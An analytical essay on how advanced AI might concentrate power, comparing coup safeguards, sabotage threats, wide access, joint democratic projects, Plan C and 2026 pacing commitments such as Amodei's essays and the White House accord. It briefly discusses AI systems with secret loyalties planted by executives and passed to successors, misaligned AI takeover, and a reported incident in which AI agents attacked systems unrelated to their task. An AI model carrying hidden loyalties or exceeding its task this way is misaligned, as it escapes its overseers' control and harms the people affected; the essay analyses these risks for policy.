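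In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a longer-term plan in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This adds a path on which both governments remain in charge for a decade and neither has to win first. The team recommends this path but does not predict it, and considers it only plausible enough to aim for. *AI 2040* therefore shows how a slower, multipolar transition might work, but gives no reason to think one is more likely than it seemed before.

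Despite the delay and strict limits on AI progress and robot production, world output still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70% a year. A dividend paid to citizens helps the average person's wealth rise by a similar factor. If two countries began the decade with equal economies and one grew by 70% a year and the other by 60%, the slower one would end it with about 55% of the other's output. An agreement on the pace of AI might therefore also have to settle how the gains are divided, or the slower country would have a growing reason to leave.

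One reader of *AI 2040* objected that it leaves out the obvious possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies, that candidates would compete to offer drastic solutions, and that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal authority. The reader also doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of such dangerous technology. If so, slowing the race between countries could put the most capable AI systems under one head of government, creating another route to hegemony.

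### Shared assumptions

Agreement among several exercises may be weak evidence, because many of their authors know and read each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues learned from tabletop games before writing *AI 2027*. CFG sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing its own. If everyone starts from a race between the US and China, they will tend to find the same dangers.

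If n equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five estimates are as informative as about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are as informative as only about 1.7.

Repeating an exercise therefore helps much less than changing its assumptions. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, which prepare officials and executives for disruption by advanced AI. These give participants a lot of practice, but a few games designed by people who disagree with RAND about AI might add more evidence about the future than another hundred of the same kind.

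### The chance that a few people take control

Probability estimates are easier to compare and criticise than scenarios. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which Forethought published under the writer's pseudonym in November 2026, gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

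More than half of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely are an autocratic country pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Reducing the first risk can increase the second, because helping a democracy's leading company stay ahead of an autocracy also makes that company a more powerful partner for the elected leader.

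Routes led by a company's own leader add up to about 8%. This figure is low mainly because the home government could notice the company's growing power and step in. The 8% presumably excludes partnerships with a head of government, so companies have a part in more of the total risk than that figure covers.

Cotra is more worried about companies, because a leading company could keep its best models secret. The disagreement is largely about whether the government would notice in time. It could send inspectors, cut off electricity or arrest executives if it acted early, but these powers might be useless against a company whose AI already controlled important military systems. The American restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 shows that a government can act against such a company, though limiting sales is much easier than stopping a takeover.

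A government strong enough to stop a company could also use the company's AI for its own ends. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a head of state with an obedient AI workforce could stage a coup even in an established democracy. Audits and other safeguards could reduce this danger, but competition among AI companies alone would not remove it, because a leader needs only one willing supplier.

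The 23% combines direct gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. To illustrate such a model, suppose a takeover requires a leader to attempt it (30%), overcome the opposition (40%) and then keep power (50%). Multiplying these gives 6%. Raising each input by ten percentage points gives 12%, so modest changes in judgement can double the result. Splitting a route into steps helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

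The 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people also assumes that alignment succeeds. If superintelligence is certain to arrive but alignment has only a 60% chance of success, the estimate falls to about 14%, provided that no small group could keep control without alignment. It falls to about 6% with the 75% chance of AI takeover that the AI Futures Project uses as an example for development at full speed. Neither reduction should reassure someone worried about hegemony, because an AI might be the hegemon in many of the cases where alignment fails.

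Even with alignment solved, rule by a few people and hegemony are different things:

| | Fewer than 25 people have control | Control is wider |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant power** | A dictator whose country dominates the world | A democratic state or coalition that no rivals can constrain |
| **Several powers** | A few autocrats who divide the world or keep competing | Many states and companies that cooperate or are in runaway competition |

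The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would probably fall in the top left of this table if its committee kept control, although it was meant as the hopeful ending. An American-led democratic order would be in the top right, and therefore outside the 23%, even if no other country could ever challenge it.

The other 77% therefore includes outcomes besides runaway competition. Suppose one forecaster divides it into 25 percentage points for a democratic hegemon, 30 for peaceful cooperation and 22 for runaway competition, while another divides it into 5, 12 and 60. If both also assume that a single power dominates whenever fewer than 25 people have control, the first puts hegemony at 48% and runaway competition at 22%, and the second puts them at 28% and 60%. Both agree with nonplus's 23% for rule by a few, but they disagree about whether hegemony or runaway competition is more likely. To compare the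 two outcomes, forecasters would have to estimate separately how likely one power is to dominate and, if several remain, how likely they are to be able to stop racing.

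## What to do if one actor tends to win

People who expect leads in AI to tend to grow until one actor dominates disagree about what to do. Some want to stop whoever is ahead, and some want to give everyone else comparable AI. Others assume that one actor will win and try to influence which one it is and what rules it must follow. These aims can conflict, because a measure that makes the eventual winner more trustworthy can also make it more likely that one actor wins.

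### Safeguards against a coup

An actor could become dominant by first taking over its own country with the kind of obedient AI workforce that Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns about. According to the report, armies competing with each other could deploy such systems before anyone had made them safe. Forethought wants governments to set principles for their own use of AI beforehand. These could list the orders that a military AI must refuse and the people, besides the head of state, who may give it instructions.

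An AI could also have a secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to build one into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to their successors. Auditors therefore need to check each model before it helps build the next one. Their checks are less reliable if they depend on AI tools from the same company.

The report also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose each of three providers has a 10% chance of selling a system with a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least two of the three systems are disloyal is about 3%, so a government that acts only when two systems agree is safer than one with a single provider. But the chance that at least one is disloyal is 27%. If each provider's system controlled a third of the government's drones, a mutiny by some of the drones would be more likely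 than with a single provider. Distillation could make things worse, since a model that learns from another model's answers might pick up some of that model's hidden aims.

Another danger is that only a few senior people might have access to superhuman help in strategy, persuasion or hacking. To address this, Forethought proposes sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders. If a legislature and the courts had the same model as the president, they could at least ask it what someone in the president's position might be planning.

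*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a proposal by Dwarkesh Patel that would limit exclusive access in another way. Amodei has suggested that companies wait, perhaps 60 days, before using a new model to train its successor. Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. He argues that letting the public use a model is less dangerous than letting the model build its successor, so a company that won't release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one.

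Patel's rule would also make it harder to build several generations in secret. If training takes three months, a company that starts on the next model immediately can produce four generations a year. With a 60-day wait after each release, it could produce two or three, and its rivals could study each one before work on the next began. But dangerous models would reach the public sooner. Patel also thinks a stream of ever stronger models might become so unpopular that governments would react strongly.

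These safeguards wouldn't stop a foreign government from pulling ahead, or a company from becoming dominant by legal means. But they would still be useful if someone was going to win anyway, because a democracy that had them would be a safer winner.

### Threatening sabotage

States could also try to deter each other from seeking dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate, the others would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from seeking dominance.

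The threat of sabotage is more believable the closer the leader seems to domination. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the leader came to dominate, and sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing that. If the rival thinks there is a 10% chance of domination, sabotage saves it 6 units on average. At 50%, sabotage saves it 30. A rival that expects to lose 20 units to retaliation would therefore hold back at 10% and attack at 50%. So the threat is least believable early on, when sabotage would be easiest. By the time it is most believable, the leader may already have AI that can defend its data centres.

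The main objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Progress inside an AI company is much harder to identify than a nuclear strike, so a rival might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack a nuclear-armed state. The victim might not be able to tell a limited attack on its data centres from the start of a wider war, especially if the attack also cut off electricity to cities. Unlike nuclear retaliation, this sabotage would come before any harm had been done. In that respect it is closer to the preventive war that some Americans considered in the 1940s than to the nuclear standoff that followed.

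Sabotage might also delay a company less than its supporters hope, because the company can keep copies of its model and research elsewhere. There is little reason to expect the threat of sabotage alone to be enough. In Root's model, rivals sabotage each other when they fail to cooperate, and in the *Intelligence Rising* games the losing bloc often attacked.

A milder threat is to withhold supplies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that, to get access to the leader's model weights, other countries could threaten to restrict essential components for making chips. If the leader's computing power were growing 2.5-fold a year, as the industry's new capacity is, a complete cut-off would leave it with 63% of what it would otherwise have had after six months, and 40% after a year. This could stop a leader that needed several years to become dominant, but one that needed only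 six months might accept the loss.

### Giving everyone powerful AI

Companies and governments can help everyone else keep up, through open weights and cheap access, instead of holding the leader back. Supporters of this approach often argue that some of the worst disasters of the last century happened because a person or party had too much power, while technologies such as printing and the mobile phone spread widely and did more good than harm. On this view, people who want to keep AI in a few hands need more than thought experiments to show that it is different from those technologies.

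Their opponents reply that variety is not a benefit in itself. Few people would feel safer if many more groups had biological weapons. Some of the danger from AI is also real today, since GLM-5.3 can break into recent versions of Firefox. The historical argument is therefore stronger evidence that concentrated power is dangerous than that widely available AI is safe.

A better argument for plurality is that it leaves room for mistakes. If one AI controls everything, its makers have to get its values right the first time. If there are many, people can learn from the failures of early systems, and the well-behaved ones can help contain the others. Suppose any powerful AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. With a single dominant AI, the chance of disaster is 20%. With five equally strong AIs whose failures are independent, the chance that most are misaligned is about 6%. But if attack is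 so much easier than defence that one misaligned AI is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is about 67%.

Misuse by people follows the same pattern. If each user of a model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, a thousand users create a risk of about 0.1% a year, and a million users create a risk of about 63%. Defenders also get the model, but it helps them more against hacking than against biological weapons, where a defence could take years to develop. The case for releasing weights is therefore stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for one that can help design a virus, provided defenders have already had the hacking model for some months.

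Wide access to models would also be of limited help in preventing hegemony, because it evens out the quality of models but not the number of chips each actor has. The leader can also keep its newest model to itself while studying everything its rivals publish.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would focus on spreading defensive tools. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also suggested physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions. If three countries each held a third of the weights, none could run the model without the other two. This would be good protection against a coup, but any one country could block the model's use in an emergency. It also wouldn't stop any of them from training another model at home.

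### When a close race protects pluralism

A follower that slows down to make its AI safer gives the leader more time to become dominant, so racing can help keep power spread out. Suppose, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, that an attack takes five months and a defence takes two. A follower six months behind loses, because its defence is ready only after eight months. If it races and shortens the gap to two months, its defence is ready after four, and it survives.

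Once companies believe that nobody can win, they have less reason to race, because arriving a few months late would lose them only some customers. If most of them then slow down and one doesn't, a large lead can open up again.

Racing also makes accidents more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is known and enmity is at its maximum, shrinking the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. If these advantages correspond to the leads of six months and two months, the long lead gives a 60% chance of a working AI and a hegemon, while the short lead gives a 20% chance of a working AI and several surviving powers. If a disaster is worth nothing, the short lead is better only when the plural world is more than three times as good as hegemony. With hegemony worth 20, as in the earlier example, the short lead is better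 if the plural world is cooperative and worth 100, but not if it is runaway competition worth 30.

Slowing the leader also closes the gap, and it is less dangerous than encouraging the followers if the same rule stops the leader from cutting corners to make up time. Someone who fears hegemony therefore has good reason to prefer limiting the leader.

### Making the winner accountable

If nobody can prevent one project from pulling ahead, people can still influence what kind of project it is. Forethought considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide what an AI does when its written principles are unclear, and who may change those principles. By default, the project's board would decide, and it would also control any systems the AI built. If superintelligence soon followed, the board might be able to automate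 almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other states without bloodshed. The board could choose to give power back, for instance by publishing the weights, but nobody could force it to.

Forethought thinks this possibility makes six features of an AGI project more desirable than they would otherwise be:

| Feature | Main reason |
|---|---|
| A government leads the project, not a company | Corporate governance isn't designed for political power, and an AI loyal to a chief executive would probably lead to autocracy |
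| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
| The members are democracies, not all countries | The US is unlikely to give up so much power to a global body, and might go ahead alone if others insisted |
| The arrangement is temporary | People will be able to design a better one later, with AI's help |
| Votes are weighted by country and then fixed | No country can gain power by multiplying its population, and small countries don't get far too much influence |
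| Outsiders get large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty | They have less reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack |

Forethought thinks an AI that followed a company's official rules instead of its chief executive would be only a little better. The chief executive might outwit the board or start to ignore it. If the rules held, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society. Forethought also expects governments to take over a private project once they see how powerful it is. They would then be improvising, probably without their allies.

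The argument for including only democracies is more doubtful. Forethought points out that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one. But variety doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people, and those left out of the coalition would have no vote. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their own country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is large, but supporting such rule at home doesn't show how someone would want to run a world government.

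Fixed votes prevent a member from gaining power by growing its population, but they can leave citizens of different members with unequal influence. Suppose two members start with 60 million and 40 million people, and the smaller one uses artificial wombs or digital citizens to grow to 400 million. If every person had a vote, its share of the vote would rise from 40% to 87%. With fixed votes its share stays at 40%, but each of its citizens then has a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other country. Forethought acknowledges this tension, which seems to be one of the questions that a temporary arrangement leaves for later.

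Forethought's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. However, no member of Intelsat could have used its satellites to overpower the others. The board of an AGI project might have that power and refuse to renegotiate. It would be more reliable to design the AI to stop obeying the board after a certain date unless the members had agreed on a successor arrangement, provided the board couldn't retrain it first.

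The features that would make a winner more accountable could also make it harder to stop. Forethought thinks a private company is the actor least likely to become a world government, since its own government can step in. A coalition of democracies, by contrast, would have more military power than any single country, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

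The coalition could still be the safer choice. Suppose a leading company has a 20% chance of becoming a hegemon, and an 80% chance of being unaccountable if it does. The risk of an unaccountable hegemon is then 16%. If a winning coalition had only a 30% chance of being unaccountable, it would be safer than the company as long as its chance of becoming a hegemon was below 53%.

### One Western project or several

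In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who both worked on the coup report, argued soon afterwards that merging Western projects into one would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

A merger would appeal to someone who fears a race, because the companies would no longer have to worry about each other and could spend their combined lead over China on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with every capability known, enmity at its maximum and µ at 2, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. But a merger might alarm the remaining rival. If enmity starts at 0.5 and the merger raises it to 1, the chance of disaster falls only from 45% to 42%. That calculation also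 leaves out the effect of pooling the members' chips, which would give the merged project a larger lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead would make the country behind less willing to pause.

Combining companies into one project could improve or weaken security. A single project has fewer points of entry to protect and can afford better protection, but a thief who gets in can take the best work of every company that joined.

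A merger's effect on power within the West is clearer. With several companies, someone planning a coup has more chances to find a willing partner, but the other companies can give courts, legislatures and loyal soldiers AI that is nearly as good. After a merger, a plotter who controls the project faces no one with comparable AI. A coup by an elected leader and a top AI company, which nonplus ranked among the most likely routes, would also take fewer steps if the company already worked for the government.

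Governments could get some of the benefits of a full merger while letting each company keep its own managers and models. They could hold every company to the same safety tests and security standards, and let the companies share safety research. If a crisis forced a merger anyway, it would be much better for several countries to control the merged project, as Forethought proposes, than for one president to control it.

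### Helping a trusted company win

Some people who want a global pause also want a backup plan. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls the pause Plan A and the backup Plan C. Under Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously agree to stop once they are on the brink of superintelligence. They then "burn the lead" by doing alignment research, with help from very advanced AI, until less careful companies have nearly caught up. At the last possible moment, they release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't agree to pause in time.

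Alexander opposes a position he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, careful companies should stop even if others carry on, their worried employees should leave, and a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't. Alexander objects that this leaves no backup, because if the most careful companies stop and the race continues, the lead passes to companies that care less.

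Opponents dispute the extent of the conflict. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pause on its own terms, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. A company with a six-month lead could try this for two months and keep a four-month lead, but a company with a one-month lead could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C. But he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C, though he isn't certain.

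Plan C also depends on having a lead that can be used up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is following much the same plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. Even the lead of about ten weeks that public models suggested in November would be little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years, although AI systems close to superintelligence might do years of work in that time.

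The trusted company also has to end the race when its time runs out, since a pause did little good in Gan's simulations if the rival's program continued afterwards. CA23 expects Anthropic to gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would permanently stop others from building dangerous AI. An actor that could do this would be close to a hegemon, so Plan C needs some of the safeguards described above as much as a government project does.

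### If every group follows Plan C

Buterin's reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), relies on a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Alexander had distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from weapons that favour people who are right, such as honest debate. Buterin puts Plan C in the same category as violence, because any group that considers itself good can use the same reasoning to justify getting ahead of everyone else. He thinks the plan is equivalent in practice to openly nationalistic calls to win the race.

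If several groups adopted Plan C, each would see the others' choices as a danger to the world. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's prediction that this would cause confrontation and an arms race. To protect its lead, each company would become more secretive and trust fewer people. The coalition meant to share the pause would keep shrinking, since a company that thinks its partner is careless has a reason to treat it as a rival.

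A simple calculation supports Buterin. Suppose five groups are each 70% sure that they are the most trustworthy. At most one of them can be right, so their average chance of being right is no more than 20%. Someone might join one of these groups because it seems the best, but people in the other four feel the same way about theirs. Some of the groups may still be more trustworthy than others, and outside evidence, such as how a company behaved when safety cost it money, might distinguish them in a way that their own confidence can't.

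Alexander answered that he does want bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. But he denied that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He wrote that one wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

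In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this answer and offers a different comparison. In it, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too? Pace's examples suggest that a good motive doesn't excuse building the same dangerous thing.

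The two sets of analogies differ in whether anyone can stop all the competitors. Mexico has a government that could arrest both groups, but Ukraine can't count on anyone to make Russia withdraw. Helping one AI company win is reckless if governments can stop them all, but if they can't, Alexander's question about who should be in front is hard to avoid. Even then, his comparison with Ukraine makes the companies look better than they should, because they, unlike the Ukrainian army, believe that what they are building might kill everyone.

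### Stopping consolidation or steering it

The same question affects how the other responses compare. Suppose a world with several powers is worth 50, one with an accountable winner 60, and one with an unaccountable winner 10. If there is an 80% chance that someone wins, and a winner has a 30% chance of being accountable, the expected value is 30.

A measure that raises a winner's chance of being accountable to 40% would raise the expected value to 34. To do as much good, a measure aimed at preventing consolidation would have to lower the chance of a winner by 16 percentage points. If consolidation depends on things governments can change, such as who gets chips or whether companies may use secret models for research, a reduction of 30 points might be possible, worth 7.5. If the leader will pull away whatever anyone does, even great effort might achieve only 2 points, worth 0.5.

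Prevention does better with these values because a world with several powers is assumed to be fairly good. If that world were worth only 30, as runaway competition was in the earlier example, lowering the chance of a winner by 30 percentage points would gain 1.5. Steering would also lose half its benefit if the measure that makes the winner more accountable raised the chance of a winner from 80% to 90%.

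A rough ranking would look like this:

| Response | If people can stop consolidation | If they can only steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Coup safeguards | 1st: they block a likely route and carry little risk | 2nd: they make any democratic winner safer |
| Wide access to AI | 2nd: it keeps rivals close, but needs limits on the most dangerous models | 4th: it adds misuse and only delays the winner |
| A shared project of democracies | 3rd: it might create the hegemon it was meant to control | 1st: it gives more people a say in what the winner does |
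| Threats of sabotage | 4th: they might work, but could start a war | 5th: they risk a war for a short delay |
| Plan C | 5th: it speeds up a race that governments could have stopped | 3rd: it depends on one group's character and a short lead |

The rankings of wide access and the shared project are the least certain. Someone who thinks defenders will cope well with misuse could rank wide access first where people can stop consolidation. Someone who expects a coalition of democracies to end up ruled by its strongest member would see little difference between the shared project and Plan C.

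The column that applies probably changes over time. While several companies are within months of each other and depend on outside suppliers for chips, governments can still stop any of them. Once a leader's AI is doing most of its research and guarding its data centres, governments may only be able to influence the leader, and later they may be unable to do even that. A coalition could not negotiate voting weights and guarantees for outsiders during the few months of a breakout, so governments that hope to prevent a winner would have to start those talks while prevention still looked possible.

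## What to do if competition tends to continue

If competition tends to continue, no one can win permanently. Leads fade, followers copy, and anyone who seeks dominance faces a coalition strong enough to stop them. Trying to hold back a would-be hegemon is then mostly wasted effort, and the main danger is what rivals keep giving up to keep pace with one another. Slowing the competition becomes more valuable because no victory will end it.

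An agreement should also be easier to reach, since rivals in most of the race models stop racing when winning brings no lasting prize. But ordinary profits can keep them racing, and the agreement has to last as long as the rivalry does.

### Why a pause only delays the pressure

Suppose that each year competition wears away 2% of what people value. After fifty years, 36% is left. If everyone stops competing for one year and then resumes, 37% is left. A rule that halved the yearly loss would leave about 60% if it lasted all fifty years, but only 38% if it collapsed after five.

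A pause does more good if it gives people time to solve a problem that will stay solved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

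This is a good argument for buying time to work on alignment, because everyone can keep using a method once someone has found it. It doesn't apply to military spending or value erosion, which would resume when the pause ended.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist yet. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools so that slowing down would be possible later, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

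Amodei's September essay did call for a slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
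- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. It could not have taken the other steps alone, and Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

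On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump compared the accord to a constitution and, on the same day, repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

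The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on board oversight is also weak, because each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

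*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

Anthropic also decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.) As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models.

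| Attempt | What someone committed to | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing; it is a request to the US government | Whether anyone builds the tools, or uses them |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | The pace of every company, including Anthropic |
| White House accord, September, with dates added in December | Six companies hire auditors and set internal standards | The pace of development, the end date for audits, and companies that didn't sign |
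| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic delays one pretraining run and tries a 14-day wait | Anthropic's other research, and all its rivals |

The accord covers several competitors but doesn't limit their speed. Anthropic's November measures affect only its own speed. A lasting slowdown needs to limit several rivals at once and give each a way to check the others, and none of the four attempts did both.

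### How much time the delays gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow progress. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the team thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Waiting periods gain more time because they apply again to each new model.

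| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

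Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Because both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But the delays would have to be several times longer to reach the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for.

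The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first proposal to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the slower speed to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models might be enough to reach the danger point. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, or by less if research continues during them.

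Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the delay sets back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic also loses only a few days of its research lead, though it may have to wait longer to release a profitable product. The delay would then be a modest sacrifice, and one that rivals could make without falling far behind. Even a setback of a few days could bring a larger benefit, because six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal.

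A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's refusal to stop completely while others continue. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping would then give up the better odds. This argument assumes, as Plan C does, that the first builder determines the outcome. If nobody can win permanently, the rival builds its AI too, and Anthropic's success can't prevent the rival's failure. If the two results are independent and one failure is enough for a disaster, the overall chance of a good outcome is 48% whoever builds first. A rule for both developers that raised each one's chance to 90% would raise the overall chance to 81%.

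### How to check and enforce a limit

Another commenter on the same post asks whether anyone could tell if Anthropic's delay was real. The company might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders couldn't tell, but evaluators working inside the company could. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, as the accord seems to allow, has more reason to be lenient.

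A rule also needs something that inspectors can measure. Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models whose capabilities pass a threshold unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to check because inspectors can count chips, whereas experts can disagree for months about whether a model is safe enough. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, and accepts that this would require contested judgements.

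Amodei's waiting period would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing many small improvements and claiming that none of them was significant. A cap doesn't have this weakness. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

Competitors also tend to move their effort to whatever a rule leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that the US, Britain and Japan could have. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later. A rule that covered only pretraining would probably lead companies to spend more on the later stages of training and on new algorithms.

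Better inspection allows smaller penalties. If a company can make $2 billion by cheating and has a 20% chance of getting caught, only a fine above $10 billion makes cheating unprofitable. If the chance is 80%, a fine of just over $2.5 billion is enough. Few companies could pay the larger fine, and a company that expected to go bankrupt anyway would have little reason to fear it. Lawsuits over harm are a useful addition, but Amodei thinks liability alone isn't enough to make companies safe, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because the incentives don't line up.

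Within one country, a government can impose penalties like these. Between countries, the usual penalty for cheating is that the others stop complying too, which works only if they notice before they have fallen too far behind. They can also deny the cheating country chips, chipmaking equipment or access to their markets. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, though China and the US would need to agree on who controlled the supply.

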